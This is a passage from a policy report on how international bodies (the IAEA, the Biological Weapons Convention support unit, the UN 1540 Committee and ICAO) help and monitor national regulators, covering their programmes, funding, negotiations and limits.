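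In 2005 the Board approved a stricter text, which restores the reporting requirement and the agency's right to inspect. A country that signs it must also tell the agency as soon as it decides to build a nuclear facility. For a small state this still means little work in an ordinary year, but someone in the government has to know who holds nuclear material and be able to let an inspector in.

Existing protocols did not change automatically, because each state had to agree to the new text in an exchange of letters. For years the agency kept issuing conclusions for states with the old text, but it has now stopped because it has no sound basis for them. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that the agency drew conclusions for 175 of 190 states that year, and that the other 15 all had old protocols. By the end of June 2025, 86 states had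 the new text and 13 still had the old one. An exchange of letters takes little expertise, so the change was probably not a priority for the remaining states, as with Iceland and its missing chemical weapons clauses. Losing the yearly conclusion may have prompted some states to act. In the year to June 2025, Cyprus, Mongolia, Oman, Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, and Zambia changed their protocols, and Saudi Arabia gave up its protocol, which brought the full set of duties into force there.

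### Building the national system

Lawyers in the IAEA's Office of Legal Affairs help governments draft nuclear laws, and the agency publishes handbooks and a model regulation for them to adapt. The IAEA (2025) reports that this assistance continued in 2024–2025. The lawyers helped prepare a joint review of Ghana's nuclear law and the safeguards regulations under it.

A government that wants to know how well its whole system works can request an advisory mission, which the agency calls ISSAS. Any state with a safeguards agreement may ask, even one with no significant nuclear activities. The IAEA (2021) guidelines recommend applying a year ahead, because the government first has to assess itself and send its laws, procedures and known gaps to the team. Four to seven people then visit for three to seven working days. They read documents, interview officials, and watch how staff at a reactor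 or laboratory keep their records. The government receives a draft report within about a month and can correct facts in it but not change the recommendations. The final report includes an action plan with dates, and a second mission may follow two to four years later.

The agency carried out 24 of these missions in 23 countries between 2004 and October 2021. Bangladesh, Cameroon, Ghana and Bolivia have since received one each. A national authority can also use the mission's report at home. The Asia-Pacific Safeguards Network's *IAEA SSAC Advisory Service Missions (ISSAS)* describes it as leverage with national decision makers, which may help an office that has failed to persuade its finance ministry to fund more staff.

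COMPASS, launched in 2020, gives a few national authorities several years of capacity-building. Guatemala, Jordan, Malaysia, Rwanda, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye and Uzbekistan took part in the pilot, which ran until March 2023. Bangladesh, Bolivia, Cameroon and Ghana joined for 2024–2026. An advisory mission identifies what is missing in six areas:

- laws and regulations
- accounting and reporting
- import and export controls
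- information systems
- inspections
- staff and training

The agency and the government then agree on a workplan, and the agency looks for up to three partner countries with suitable experience to add to its own help. In 2024 COMPASS delivered 16 activities, according to the IAEA's *Progress brief*. These included accounting training for Bangladesh's regulator and a practice inspection at Rooppur, the country's first nuclear power station. By early 2025 COMPASS had 18 partner countries, nine of which had given money for the current cycle. One of the nine, Saudi Arabia, had received help in the pilot.

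COMPASS relies mainly on voluntary contributions. The IAEA's *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* explains that the regular budget covers inspections, while developing new capabilities depends heavily on donors. This helps explain why COMPASS had reached only eleven states by its second cycle. Ordinary training reaches many more states. In the year to June 2025, the agency trained more than 358 people from 147 states at over 20 events.

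There is little evidence on what this support achieves. The IAEA credits the COMPASS pilot with new laws, regulations or procedures across the seven states. On the IAEA's *COMPASS* page, a Malaysian official calls the programme "a game changer" and mentions revised regulations and better training. But the agency's quarterly reviews are internal and mainly track progress against each workplan, and it has only planned a study of lasting effects. ISSAS reports go to the host government, which decides whether to share them. A useful evaluation would compare how many accounting reports were late or contained errors before and after the help, in these countries and in similar ones that received none. The IAEA should already have most of the data, since it receives those reports.

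The agency also helps states protect nuclear and radioactive material against theft and smuggling, through *Integrated Nuclear Security Support Plans*. These plans address threats from criminals or terrorists rather than from the government. A country requests a mission, draws up a plan with the agency, and reviews it jointly about every three years. In the scheme's first 15 years, the IAEA worked with 112 countries and held about 105 reviews, according to Diplomacy & Commerce's *15 Years of the Integrated Nuclear Security Support Plan*. Paraguay used its mission to prepare its first national nuclear security plan. The plans reach many more countries than COMPASS does, perhaps partly because a government finds it easier to ask for protection from smugglers than to invite scrutiny of its nuclear material accounts.

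### What the advisers tell the inspectors

The IAEA tries to keep its advisory missions apart from its inspections. The ISSAS guidelines state that a mission "is not a safeguards inspection". The team normally includes an inspector from a section that does not cover the host country. The mission's report does not attribute comments to individual officials, and the government can identify confidential information in advance.

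The separation between assistance and inspection is incomplete. The final report goes to "relevant IAEA staff" as well as the government, and the training section, which follows up the action plan, stays in touch with the inspecting division's officer for that country. Information also flows from evaluation to assistance, because the agency uses a questionnaire from its evaluation of each state to find weak spots in the national system and can then offer help with them. This sharing seems tolerable for a government that has lost track of some laboratory samples, but it gives a government that is hiding plutonium good reason not to invite the team.

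### Promotion and policing

The IAEA's statute gives it the main task of promoting the peaceful benefits of nuclear technology, although people who call for an "IAEA for AI" usually have its inspectors in mind. Through its technical cooperation programme, the agency helps countries use nuclear methods in medicine, farming, research and power generation. Its accounting handbook advises governments to keep the office that counts nuclear material independent of anyone who promotes nuclear energy. The agency itself follows this advice only to the extent of putting the two jobs in separate departments under one director general.

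One reason the IAEA combines promoting nuclear technology with inspecting its use is political. Countries that gave up nuclear weapons under the NPT expected access to peaceful technology in return, and an agency that only inspected them would have offered them much less. Promotion can also help the inspectors, because officials planning a country's first nuclear power station have to talk to the agency early. In December 2024, three IAEA departments, including nuclear energy and safeguards, ran a joint workshop in Finland for countries planning their first station. The objection to combining the two roles is that the agency might go easy on countries whose nuclear programmes it has encouraged. Its technical help might also bring a country closer to a bomb, which political scientists have tried to test with data.

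### Does nuclear aid spread nuclear weapons?

Matthew Fuhrmann's *Spreading Temptation* (2009) examines more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements that pairs of countries signed between 1950 and 2000. Fuhrmann found that countries with more agreements were more likely to start a weapons programme and more likely to succeed in building a weapon, even after allowing for other influences such as wealth and conflict. This was especially true of countries that faced military threats. The link held even for aid that looks harmless, such as training scientists or supplying research reactors. Fuhrmann argues that civilian aid makes a weapons programme cheaper and gives leaders more confidence that it will work. One case study is India, which got the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test from a research reactor that Canada had supplied in the 1950s.

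Those were deals between governments, whereas *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014), by Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow, examined the IAEA's own aid. They studied the agency's technical cooperation programme from 1972 onwards, focusing on projects related to the nuclear fuel cycle, the chain of processes from mining uranium to dealing with used fuel. Countries that received this type of help were more likely to seek nuclear weapons, and the effect was large and statistically significant. This result is more awkward for the agency, because its safeguards department has to watch for the weapons programmes that its technical projects may have encouraged.

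Fuhrmann's critics replied in the same journal in 2010, and the argument has continued since. A government that privately wants the option of a bomb has good reason to ask for reactors and training, so aid and weapons programmes could occur together even if the aid did not influence any government's decision to seek weapons. Showing that the aid came first does little to rule this out, since a government may keep the option open for years before it decides. Fuhrmann also counted agreements, and some agreements never lead to a working reactor.

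Matthew Kroenig's *Importing the Bomb* (2009) focused on a narrower danger from "sensitive" assistance, meaning weapon designs, weapons-grade material, or help with plants that enrich uranium or separate plutonium. Countries that received it were more likely to acquire nuclear weapons. Nicholas Miller's *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017) disputes the wider link between nuclear energy and weapons. Miller accepts that a power programme gives a country more technical capacity, but argues that it also makes a secret weapons effort easier to detect and gives the country more to lose from sanctions, such as a fuel cutoff.

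The small number of cases limits all these studies. Only ten countries have built nuclear weapons, so a few doubtful codings can change a result. Mark Bell's *Examining Explanations for Nuclear Proliferation* (2016) tested many of the factors that earlier statistical work had linked to proliferation and found that most were poor at predicting cases outside the data used to fit the model. The evidence justifies caution about help with enrichment, reprocessing and other parts of the fuel cycle, but support is much weaker for the claim that almost any civilian aid raises the risk of proliferation.

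None of these studies measured the effect of help with nuclear material accounting. Fuhrmann's data end in 2000, before the first ISSAS mission, and COMPASS began six years after Brown and Kaplow published. Accounting training helps a country build a weapon far less than a reactor does, and it makes missing material easier to notice. It could still teach a dishonest official how large a loss inspectors would attribute to measurement error, although the IAEA already publishes the expected error for each type of plant.

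## The biological weapons support unit

The Biological Weapons Convention has almost as many members as the chemical weapons treaty, but its permanent staff is a unit of four people in Geneva. The treaty opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. Its 189 states parties promise never to develop, make, stockpile or otherwise acquire biological weapons. Article IV also requires them to prohibit and prevent such work on their own territory, but no treaty body checks whether they do. A government that suspects another of cheating can raise the matter directly or ask the UN Security Council to investigate, but any of the Council's five permanent members can veto an investigation.

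### Why the treaty has no inspectors

Counting material, as the nuclear agency does, would reveal little about biological weapons. A few cells can grow into a large culture within days, and a laboratory can destroy it even faster. Equipment that makes vaccines can also grow anthrax. The treaty's negotiators left out verification, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme for years after joining, as Russia's president acknowledged in 1992.

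In 1994 the members set up a group to negotiate a binding protocol that would fill the gap. By 2001 it had a draft that would have made states declare certain laboratories and factories, allowed visits to them and created a permanent organisation. That July the United States rejected the draft, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would put military and commercial secrets at risk. The group decided everything by consensus, so the talks stopped. Several delegations wanted to continue and could have done so without the consensus rule, according to *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (CBW Events, 2025) by Richard Guthrie, who reports on the treaty's meetings. But a protocol without the United States would have left out the world's largest biotechnology industry.

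### What four people do

The members of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) created the Implementation Support Unit in 2006, at one of the review conferences they hold about every five years. The unit sits in the Geneva branch of the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), but the treaty's members pay for it, according to the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* (2025). It started with three posts, and the 2022 review conference added a fourth until 2027.

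The unit spends much of its time on meetings. In 2026 it had to support three week-long negotiating sessions, the annual meeting of members, and informal talks in between. During the December 2025 negotiations, Guthrie saw an intern editing the live draft on the screen, putting brackets around each disputed phrase as delegates spoke.

The unit also collects the *confidence-building reports* that members agreed in 1986 to exchange every year. A government fills in forms on:

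- its research centres, laboratories and biological defence programmes
- unusual outbreaks of disease
- its policy on publishing research
- its laws and regulations
- any past weapons or defence programmes
- its vaccine factories

The reports are due by 15 April and cover the previous calendar year. The record for one year is 113 reports, about 60 per cent of the membership. By 12 September 2025, nearly five months after that year's deadline, 108 members had reported and 81 had not. The unit expected the final total to set a new record. An electronic platform introduced in 2024 and the unit's training may have helped increase reporting.

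Nobody verifies these reports. The unit stores them and helps governments fill in the forms, but it cannot inspect a laboratory to check that a form is accurate. A state that fails to report also does not risk losing money, whereas Mauritania did under the ozone treaty.

Each member is supposed to name a national contact point, the treaty's equivalent of a national authority, which also prepares the yearly report. In the Middle East, fewer members take part as the demands grow. Of the 19 members the unit counts there, 18 have named a contact point and 13 have sent reports in at least three of the past five years. Only Qatar and Saudi Arabia gave the 2022 review conference a report on their own compliance.

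The unit runs a database to match states' requests for help with offers. In 2016 the members supported a second database, for emergency help to a country attacked with biological weapons. In 2025 a draft from their negotiations still recommended that they give the unit the task and the money to build it.

### Workshops that depend on donors

Help with national laws mostly takes the form of donor-funded workshops. The European Union funded a 2024 workshop in Qatar for contact points from the Middle East and North Africa, and it pays for a fellowship for young scientists from developing countries. The Global Partnership Against the Spread of Weapons and Materials of Mass Destruction, a group of donor governments, is funding a four-year UNODA project in Africa. The Comoros joined the treaty in February 2025 and by July had held a national workshop covering how to prepare a confidence-building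 report. Under the same project, Mauritania held a workshop on its legal framework and Tunisia held one on coordination between ministries.

UNODA reports that the United States paid for a workshop in May 2026 and an exercise that July on how members would help a country after a biological attack. Canada, France, Kazakhstan, the Philippines, the United Kingdom and the EU paid for 33 experts from developing countries to attend the August 2026 negotiations.

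This arrangement makes it hard to plan. In August 2025 the unit gave members cost estimates for national and regional workshops. According to CBW Events' *WG6 discussions on national implementation and mechanism details* (2025), the unit said it could plan further ahead if *assessed contributions*, the compulsory shares that members owe, paid for a core set of workshops. It is also unclear how much the workshops achieve, because the unit lists the events it has held but not the laws that governments passed afterwards.

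### An annual meeting that ended on its first day

The unit takes its instructions from the members, who have struggled to hold a proper annual meeting. The meeting is supposed to oversee the budget and discuss the unit's yearly report, but since 2022 Russia's objections to the way observers take part have kept the members from adopting rules of procedure. In December 2025, 119 delegations came to Geneva for a meeting planned to last three days. The BWC Meeting of States Parties' *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties* (2025) records that they could agree on neither the rules nor a programme of work. The meeting ended on the first day, after they had set the dates for 2026.

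The unit can keep working during such a deadlock because its mandate runs from one review conference to the next. But nobody can easily give it new tasks or more staff in the meantime.

### The larger structure on paper

The 2022 review conference set up a working group, open to all members, to strengthen the treaty. The group received 60 days of meetings over four years, starting in 2023, and must adopt its final report by consensus. The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), which its Brazilian chair submitted that October, proposed two new mechanisms, one to fund cooperation and assistance and another to give scientific advice.

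| Proposed body | Who would sit on it | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperation steering group | 20 member states | Review project proposals and recommend which to fund |
| Cooperation advisory group | All members, for up to a day at their annual meeting | Approve the recommended projects as a single package |
| Science review group | One expert from each state that nominates one | Survey the year's scientific topics |
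| Science reporting committee | Up to 25 independent experts | Report findings and recommendations to the members |
| Temporary working groups | Up to 15 experts each | Study one technical question for a limited time |

Negotiators later raised the size of the steering group to as many as 25 states.

If one of the world's poorest countries wanted $200,000 to improve a disease laboratory, under the October 2025 draft it would submit a proposal with objectives, a timetable and a budget. The unit would advise on the design and ask other organisations whether they were already paying for something similar. The steering group would then decide whether to recommend the project. If the applicant has a seat on the group, it should stay out of that discussion. Finally, all the members would consider the recommended projects as a single list. A single state could not remove a rival's project from the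 list, but if the members decide by consensus, one objection could hold up every project on it.

The money would come from a voluntary trust fund. The draft encourages the poorest countries and small island states to contribute 5 per cent of a project's cost, and other recipients 10 per cent. In this example, the country's share would be $10,000. Up to half of that could be goods or services, and the fund would pay nothing until it received the contribution.

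Guthrie suggests judging the fund by whether it attracts new money. If donors only use it to pay for projects they would have supported anyway, it will have made no practical difference. He heard few delegates ask how to design it to bring in more money.

The science bodies would advise the members but not make policy decisions. In February 2026, negotiators agreed that assessed contributions would fund the experts on the reporting committee, according to CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026).

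The unit would have to support all of this. The October draft made the unit's fourth post permanent and added three more, making seven. Elsewhere, it assigned three new posts to the science mechanism alone. If these are the same three, the unit would get no extra staff to run the fund. Negotiators agreed in February to expand the unit but left the number of posts blank until they know how much work it will have.

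Even the full package would not provide the treaty with inspectors. The draft proposes another working group, which would develop possible verification measures and report to the review conference after next, due in 2032.

### Who wanted what in August 2026

India and other developing countries had wanted assessed contributions to pay for the cooperation fund, but had already accepted voluntary ones to help reach consensus. According to a United Nations transcript, India told the August session that, in return, the fund should be able to take money from as many sources as possible.

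The United States objected to language that would let the fund accept money from donors that are not parties to the treaty. The chair said the United States had previously supported the idea, and the American delegation did not explain the change. Every other delegation that spoke on the point in the full meeting wanted a wider pool of donors, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). The Netherlands said it would not contribute to a fund that could not accept EU money. The EU is not a party to the treaty, so the American position would exclude an organisation that already pays for much of the training.

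Delegates also disagreed about how much influence donors should have. The October draft let a government or international organisation that supplied at least 10 per cent of the fund's target observe and speak at steering group meetings. For foundations and companies, the threshold was 20 per cent. Some negotiators thought this gave donors too much influence, while others feared that donors would give less without it. CBW Events' *The closure of the Eighth Session and some reflections* (2026) reports that Russia objected to letting observers speak. In August India suggested that outside donors could instead join the larger advisory group. A second United Nations transcript shows that on the last day of the session South Africa, which was leading the talks on the fund with Canada, said there was no consensus on either the fund or the steering group.

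Russia insisted that the rules of the science mechanism require consensus, including for choosing its chair. Germany wanted to keep the words "by consensus" in brackets, which mark text that delegates have not agreed on. Supporters of the requirement say that cooperation between states rests on consensus. Critics say that it gives each state a veto, and the end of the protocol talks in 2001 supports their view.

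In a related dispute, France wanted the annual meeting to consider the recommendations of the new cooperation bodies, while some others wanted to leave such powers to the review conference. Both options have a weakness, because the annual meeting has been unable to adopt its own rules since 2022 and the review conference meets only about every five years.

Russia and the United States also clashed over verification. Russia would accept the proposed new group only if its stated purpose was to create a legally binding verification mechanism. The United States refused. Canada suggested as a compromise that the group develop recommendations, "including possible legally binding measures". India asked for any measures to apply equally to all members, and nobody objected to the principle. By the end of the week, delegates had agreed on almost all the topics for the new group.

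Countries had also long disagreed about trade. Some importing countries want to be able to challenge a refusal to sell them biological equipment or materials, while exporting countries want to decide for themselves. India and Norway led talks that produced agreement on one paragraph about transfer restrictions, mainly by recalling what earlier review conferences had said.

### The last week of talks

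By the unit's count, delegates had agreed, at least informally, on 93.5 per cent of the text by the end of the August session, up from about 75 per cent at the end of the February session. These figures make the report look closer to completion than it was. Delegates accept each paragraph on condition that they later agree on the whole report, so failure to agree on the last few paragraphs could undo the rest. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 review conference, warned in August that the whole process could collapse without agreement.

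The working group opened its final session in Geneva on 7 December 2026 without having adopted a report. UN Secretary-General António Guterres told delegates in a video message that the treaty had no permanent body to assess new science, no dedicated mechanism for cooperation and no means of verifying compliance, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026). The session was due to end on 11 December, and the annual meeting was due to run from 14 to 16 December.

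A report adopted by then would go to the 2027 review conference, which would decide whether to act on it. The chair has warned that the conference may also need to agree on interim arrangements, or the new bodies might not start work until after the 2032 conference. If the members decide nothing in 2027, the unit will lose its fourth post.

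## The Security Council committee on weapons of mass destruction

UN Security Council resolution 1540, passed in April 2004, requires every UN member to have laws and controls that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons out of the hands of *non-state actors*, such as terrorist groups and smuggling rings. Unlike the biological and chemical weapons treaties, which bind only the countries that join them, the resolution binds every member without ratification by any parliament. The Council acted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which allows the Council's 15 members to make decisions that all other UN members must carry out.

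US President George W. Bush proposed such a resolution in 2003. *UN Security Council Resolution 1540*, an account by the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, reports that the five permanent members debated an American draft for months before opening the discussion to the ten elected members. The Stimson Center (2024), a research institute in Washington, links the Council's unusual unity to the September 2001 attacks and to the exposure of A.Q. Khan, a Pakistani engineer whose network had sold nuclear technology abroad.

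Resolution 1540 requires each state to ban non-state actors from making, acquiring, moving or using weapons of mass destruction. Each state must also guard sensitive materials, police its borders and control exports and goods in transit, according to the text quoted in the Stimson Center's *UN Security Council Resolution 1540 Part II*. A country with no nuclear industry still needs the power to stop a freight company from moving centrifuge parts through its port. In the Arms Control Association's *Nearly at the Brink*, Richard Cupitt, who worked as an expert for the Council's committee from 2005 to 2012, counts more than 200 binding obligations for each state. Under the resolution, each government decides how to meet them.

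### What goes into the matrix

The Council set up the 1540 Committee, made up of its own 15 members, to monitor how states carry out the resolution. A small group of experts does the technical work, and a support unit in UNODA runs workshops and training. *The future of UN Security Council Resolution 1540 (2004)* (Spence, 2016) reports that the committee had a budget of just over $3 million in 2016. Cupitt estimates that a thorough assessment of one country's export controls can cost more than $100,000, so the whole budget would have paid for at most 30 assessments.

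The committee works mainly from documents. It asks each government to report on its laws and controls. Its experts enter the measures in a *matrix*, a standard table with a field for each type of measure, and the committee approves the result. For example, one field might cover a ban on making biological weapons, and the entry would cite the article of the penal code that contains it. By April 2016 the committee had approved 190 matrices.

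The reports were a poor guide to national law. Cupitt writes that almost all states left out many relevant laws and policies they already had, and that the committee let the experts use other sources only after this became clear. Even then, they could use only what a state publishes about itself, for example in its official gazette, or tells an international organisation. Other reports claimed too much. CSIS's *Towards Improving the United Nations Nonproliferation Mandate*, a commentary from another Washington research institute, notes that reports often cite outdated rules or rules that have nothing to do with these weapons. Syria falsely told the committee that it had no chemical weapons.

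Like the chemical weapons secretariat's figures, the matrix shows only whether a measure exists, not whether it works. Two countries that require a licence to export certain chemicals would get the same entry even if one had trained officers who examined applications and opened suspicious containers, while the other's licensing office had been empty for years.

Outsiders find it hard to fill this gap from the published tables. Gahlaut (2022), in *1540 Points of Contact (POCs)*, describes entries that cite a whole customs code or constitution, so readers must guess which clause applies. Some laws control "dangerous goods" without listing them, and others are not available in any UN language.

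The committee's measure of worldwide progress has the same weakness. Its review in late 2022 put implementation at 56 per cent, about 6 per cent more than in 2016. The Stimson Center explains that this figure is the share of matrix fields across all countries that contain an entry. A state could therefore raise the figure by adding prohibitions to its penal code, without hiring any customs officers. Better record-keeping would also raise it, as it does for the chemical weapons laws.

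The committee also avoids singling out states. It publishes each state's matrix, but when Cupitt wrote, its reports gave only worldwide totals. The chemical weapons secretariat, by contrast, names every state whose laws are incomplete.

### Action plans and contact points

A state that wants to close its gaps can write a *voluntary national implementation action plan*, which lists the missing measures and the ministry that should deal with each. Costa Rica has been preparing one since at least August 2025, when the Organization of American States led a first workshop. UNODA's *1540er Issue #4* (2026) reports that at a second workshop in April 2026, more than 40 people from nearly 20 ministries and other institutions worked on turning the government's priorities into specific measures. Germany paid for that workshop. Bringing the ministries together may be as useful as the plan itself, since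 Cupitt found that just preparing a thorough report to the committee often made officials from different agencies work together for the first time.

The committee also asks every state to name a *point of contact*, as the biological weapons treaty does. By March 2026, 157 states had done so, up from 123 in August 2020. But when Seema Gahlaut of the Stimson Center surveyed the contact points in 2021, neither the Council nor the committee had defined the job. Some coordinated all their country's work on the resolution, while others only forwarded letters.

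Gahlaut wrote to the contacts of 105 states and received 34 replies, none of them from South or East Asia. Of those who answered the relevant questions:

- 52 per cent had received no briefing on the resolution when they took the job
- 39 per cent had received any guidance from their government on what the job included
- about 55 per cent spent less than a tenth of their working time on it
- 52 per cent had never heard from the group of experts, and 23 per cent had never heard from the committee

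With so few replies, the exact percentages mean little. Response bias probably makes the picture too favourable, because officials who answer a survey about their role are likely to be more active in it than those who ignore it. Committee politics hindered one of the easier remedies, UNODA's online course on the resolution. The committee had not endorsed the course, so its website could not link to it. Most of the contact points used that website to learn about their duties, and far fewer knew of the course.

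### Malawi asks for help

The committee matches governments that need help with providers, acting as a "clearing house", in the words of a guide by UNICRI, the UN's crime and justice research institute. It has no fund of its own for drafting a country's laws or equipping its border posts. To request help, a government downloads a form from the committee's website and fills in the help it wants, the paragraph of the resolution the help relates to, and any related assistance it has already had. Its diplomats in New York then send the form to the committee's chair. A government can also put the request in its national report or action plan.

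The experts can help a state with paperwork, including its request for assistance. When a state needs a new law, a radiation detector or a course for customs officers, the committee publishes the request and looks for a donor or organisation willing to help.

Malawi went through most of these steps. In 2013 it had help with a law to carry out the Biological Weapons Convention from VERTIC, a non-governmental organisation that advises governments on such laws. The committee also visited Malawi at the government's invitation, and Malawi then submitted an action plan and a request for assistance. The request was directly related to VERTIC's earlier work, so VERTIC was an obvious candidate to continue it. But by July 2016 the committee had not told VERTIC about the request, according to Scott Spence, who ran VERTIC's programme on national laws.

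Spence traces this to the design of the matching system, in which the committee recognised offers from governments and international organisations but gave no official role to civil society groups, even those that had already worked in the country. VERTIC had an interest in changing this. Spence does not say whether another provider took up the request. In July 2025, Malawi still had no law on chemical weapons. VERTIC had worked on a different law, but resolution 1540 also requires controls on chemical weapons, so Malawi still lacked at least part of what it needed.

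### Hundreds of offers, three requests a year

Few governments use the system. Spence calculates that the committee received about three requests for assistance and three action plans a year between 2010 and 2015. Its members and experts meanwhile took part in an average of 63 outreach events a year. Requests were no more frequent a decade later. In 2025 the committee's website announced requests from only Madagascar, Benin and Guatemala (1540 Committee, *What's New?*, 2025). UNICRI's guide appears to show a total of 29 requests as of June 2024, 14 of them from Africa.

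The Stimson Center built a database of more than 1,400 relevant projects and programmes, funded or run by over 90 organisations. Yet a 2021 paper listed on the Center's *Assistance Support Initiative* page found that some formal requests for assistance went unmatched. Each donor has its own application rules, often with technical criteria, and a ministry that lacks the staff to control exports may also lack the staff to write a good proposal. No central UN list showed such a ministry which programmes were open to it.

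Donors' preferences also affect how much help each country gets. UNODA has a trust fund for some activities, but contributing governments often specify how their money may be used. Gahlaut writes in *United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540 Implementation* (2019) that countries donors consider dangerous or diplomatically important get too much help and others too little. In some countries popular with donors, several of them offer similar courses, and officials joke about colleagues who attend training for a living.

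Recipients cause difficulties too. A foreign ministry often handles the request, while customs or the health ministry would have to use the help. These agencies may not share information with one another, let alone with a foreign donor. Donors want results by a fixed date to justify further spending, and if none appear, their reminders can sound to the recipient like threats to cut funding. Gahlaut bases these observations on 12 years of training and outreach with more than 2,000 officials from about 60 countries, which is wide experience but not a systematic sample.

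Even the resolution's vocabulary puts some governments off. It uses the term "export controls", although the usual aim is to license and track sensitive goods, not to stop their sale. Ministers in a country that is trying to increase its exports take the term as a proposal to reduce them. Gahlaut recommends "strategic trade management", the term that many fast-growing developing countries use.

Spence proposed holding fewer conferences and visiting more countries. The committee visited 14 countries between 2012 and mid-2016, and four of them later sent a request, three with an action plan. The visits seem to have worked better than the conferences, but the committee goes only where a government invites it. Spence accepts that these governments were already committed, so a visit might achieve less with a government that had not thought of asking for one.

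UNODA's support unit has to look for donors as well. In November 2025 it asked the Global Partnership, which also funds biological weapons work, to pay for an AI tool that would help officials recognise controlled goods. The unit was still inviting partners in June 2026.

### The price of not judging

The most detailed study of how the committee came to work this way is Sarah Shirazyan's *Building a Universal Counter-Proliferation Regime*, which draws on 52 in-depth interviews, fieldwork and observation. The committee does well by its own measures of success, as 179 states have submitted reports and the average country lists more than 145 measures. But Shirazyan finds the system's performance weak when judged by what it has accomplished, and attributes this to the committee's early efforts to win acceptance from governments. The methods that won acceptance later limited the committee's ability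 to manage how states carry out the resolution.

In slides posted by CSIS, Shirazyan writes more bluntly that the voluntary approach produced an "unprecedented political consensus" but affected the quality of what states did at home, and that the committee did not make good use of its assistance system. Interviews and observation are a sensible way to find out why an institution developed as it did, but they cannot show how much dangerous material is better guarded because of it, and no one has good figures for that.

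The fifteen governments on the Security Council had imposed duties on all the others, and many states questioned whether the Council had the right to do so. The committee therefore presented itself as a source of information and help, and stressed that it did not impose sanctions. Cupitt criticizes the committee's resources but thinks this approach worked. States rarely challenged the resolution when they had a formal opportunity, and by 2012 almost every state had voted to support it, either in the Council or in another international body.

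The best evidence for this defence is that most states reported even though the resolution's request for a report was not binding. In 2011, 24 states had still not reported. The number of reports has since reached 179, which leaves 14 UN members that have not reported. If the committee had published a list of offenders, it might well have received fewer and less candid reports.

But a first report requires little of a government. Liberia last reported in 2013, and UNODA staff were discussing an update with its officials in April 2026. A government can report once, get credit for it and do nothing further. The number of reports is therefore a better measure of whether states accept the committee than of whether they control dangerous goods.

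The committee may no longer need to be so careful. By 2019, Gahlaut thought that doubts about the resolution's legitimacy mattered much less than they had ten years earlier. Officials tacitly admitted raising them as an excuse when their leaders did not want to act. Gahlaut still argued against a stricter committee, because trying to define violations or change the resolution's legal status could reopen old disputes and undo years of work.

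Some countries use peer review to assess the quality of controls without giving the committee the power to judge. The Philippines and Singapore carried out a peer review of export controls, and the 1540 Committee published the outcome in January 2025. Botswana and South Africa held a similar exchange on border and export controls later that year. A visiting customs officer can see whether anyone checks the licences, which the matrix cannot show. But these reviews are voluntary, and a government with an unstaffed licensing office is unlikely to volunteer.

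### Six experts and a review due in 2027

The committee's mandate now runs until 30 November 2032, under the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2663 (2022)* (2022), which the Council adopted unanimously. Before December 2027, and again before the mandate ends, the committee must review how all states are carrying out resolution 1540. Britain and the United States voted for the extension but complained that a single Council member, which neither named, had blocked stronger measures, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Extends Mandate of Committee Monitoring Nuclear, Biological, Chemical Weapons* (2022). The American delegate said the rejected proposals would have helped the committee and its experts support states more fairly and quickly. Russia, which co-sponsored the resolution, said the committee's success depended on respect for all states and their interests.

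Similar disputes have since slowed the committee's ordinary work. It began 2025 without a chair and announced the election of Panama's ambassador only in June. Its members could not agree on a programme of work for that year, even after six revisions of the draft. The committee also began 2026 without a chair, so whichever country held the Council's monthly presidency filled in, and the United States gave the annual briefing on 16 March. The members did adopt a programme for 2026, from a single draft that Britain prepared. The British diplomat who worked on it told UNODA that it deliberately avoided areas likely to cause disagreement.

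The group of experts is meant to have nine members, but Security Council Report (2026), an independent organisation that follows the Council, counted six in March, with the three vacancies still before the committee. The group had shrunk to two by mid-2012, and at a Council meeting in 2024 a delegate complained of "repeated obstructions" to compromises that would have allowed six appointments to go ahead without delay, the United Nations reported. In a March 2026 statement to the Council, *Resolution 1540 remains as important to international security today*, the UK government said that "unwarranted objections" had also kept the experts from regional and thematic events.

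These six people have to help update the matrices of 193 countries for the 2027 review, or about 32 each. In 2006, eight experts prepared the committee's first full report, which covered 129 countries, or about 16 each. The committee asked governments to send new information by the end of May 2026. Cuts to UN staff have slowed translation, which leaves less time to check what governments send.

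## Auditing national regulators: aviation and a proposed AI organisation

The experts who monitor resolution 1540 can read a country's licensing law, but they cannot see whether anyone works in the licensing office. By contrast, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency in Montreal with 193 member states, sends auditors to the government offices that apply its minimum standards for flying. ICAO does not inspect airlines or airports. Each country's regulator certifies the airlines, licenses the pilots and keeps checking both.

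This division of labour lets a small international staff cover a large industry. ICAO carried out almost 100 audits and related activities from 2022 to 2024, while airlines now make about 38 million flights a year.

### Eight elements and 790 questions

ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach* divides a national oversight system into eight "critical elements". A state has to set up the first five, and the last three cover how it uses them. The scores below are averages for 159 states.

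| Critical element | What the state needs | 2014 (%) | 2024 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Aviation law | An act that gives inspectors access to aircraft, premises and records | 73.9 | 78.3 |
| 2. Regulations | Detailed rules that match ICAO's standards | 65.8 | 74.9 |
| 3. Authority | An agency with clear functions and enough staff and money | 60.8 | 72.6 |
| 4. Qualified staff | Minimum qualifications and regular training for technical staff | 48.5 | 63.2 |
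| 5. Guidance and tools | Manuals, equipment and transport for inspectors | 63.8 | 71.7 |
| 6. Licensing | Checks before anyone receives a licence or certificate | 69.4 | 74.0 |
| 7. Surveillance | Planned inspections of those who hold one | 58.6 | 63.1 |
| 8. Resolving problems | Timely correction of faults, with penalties if necessary | 55.1 | 57.1 |

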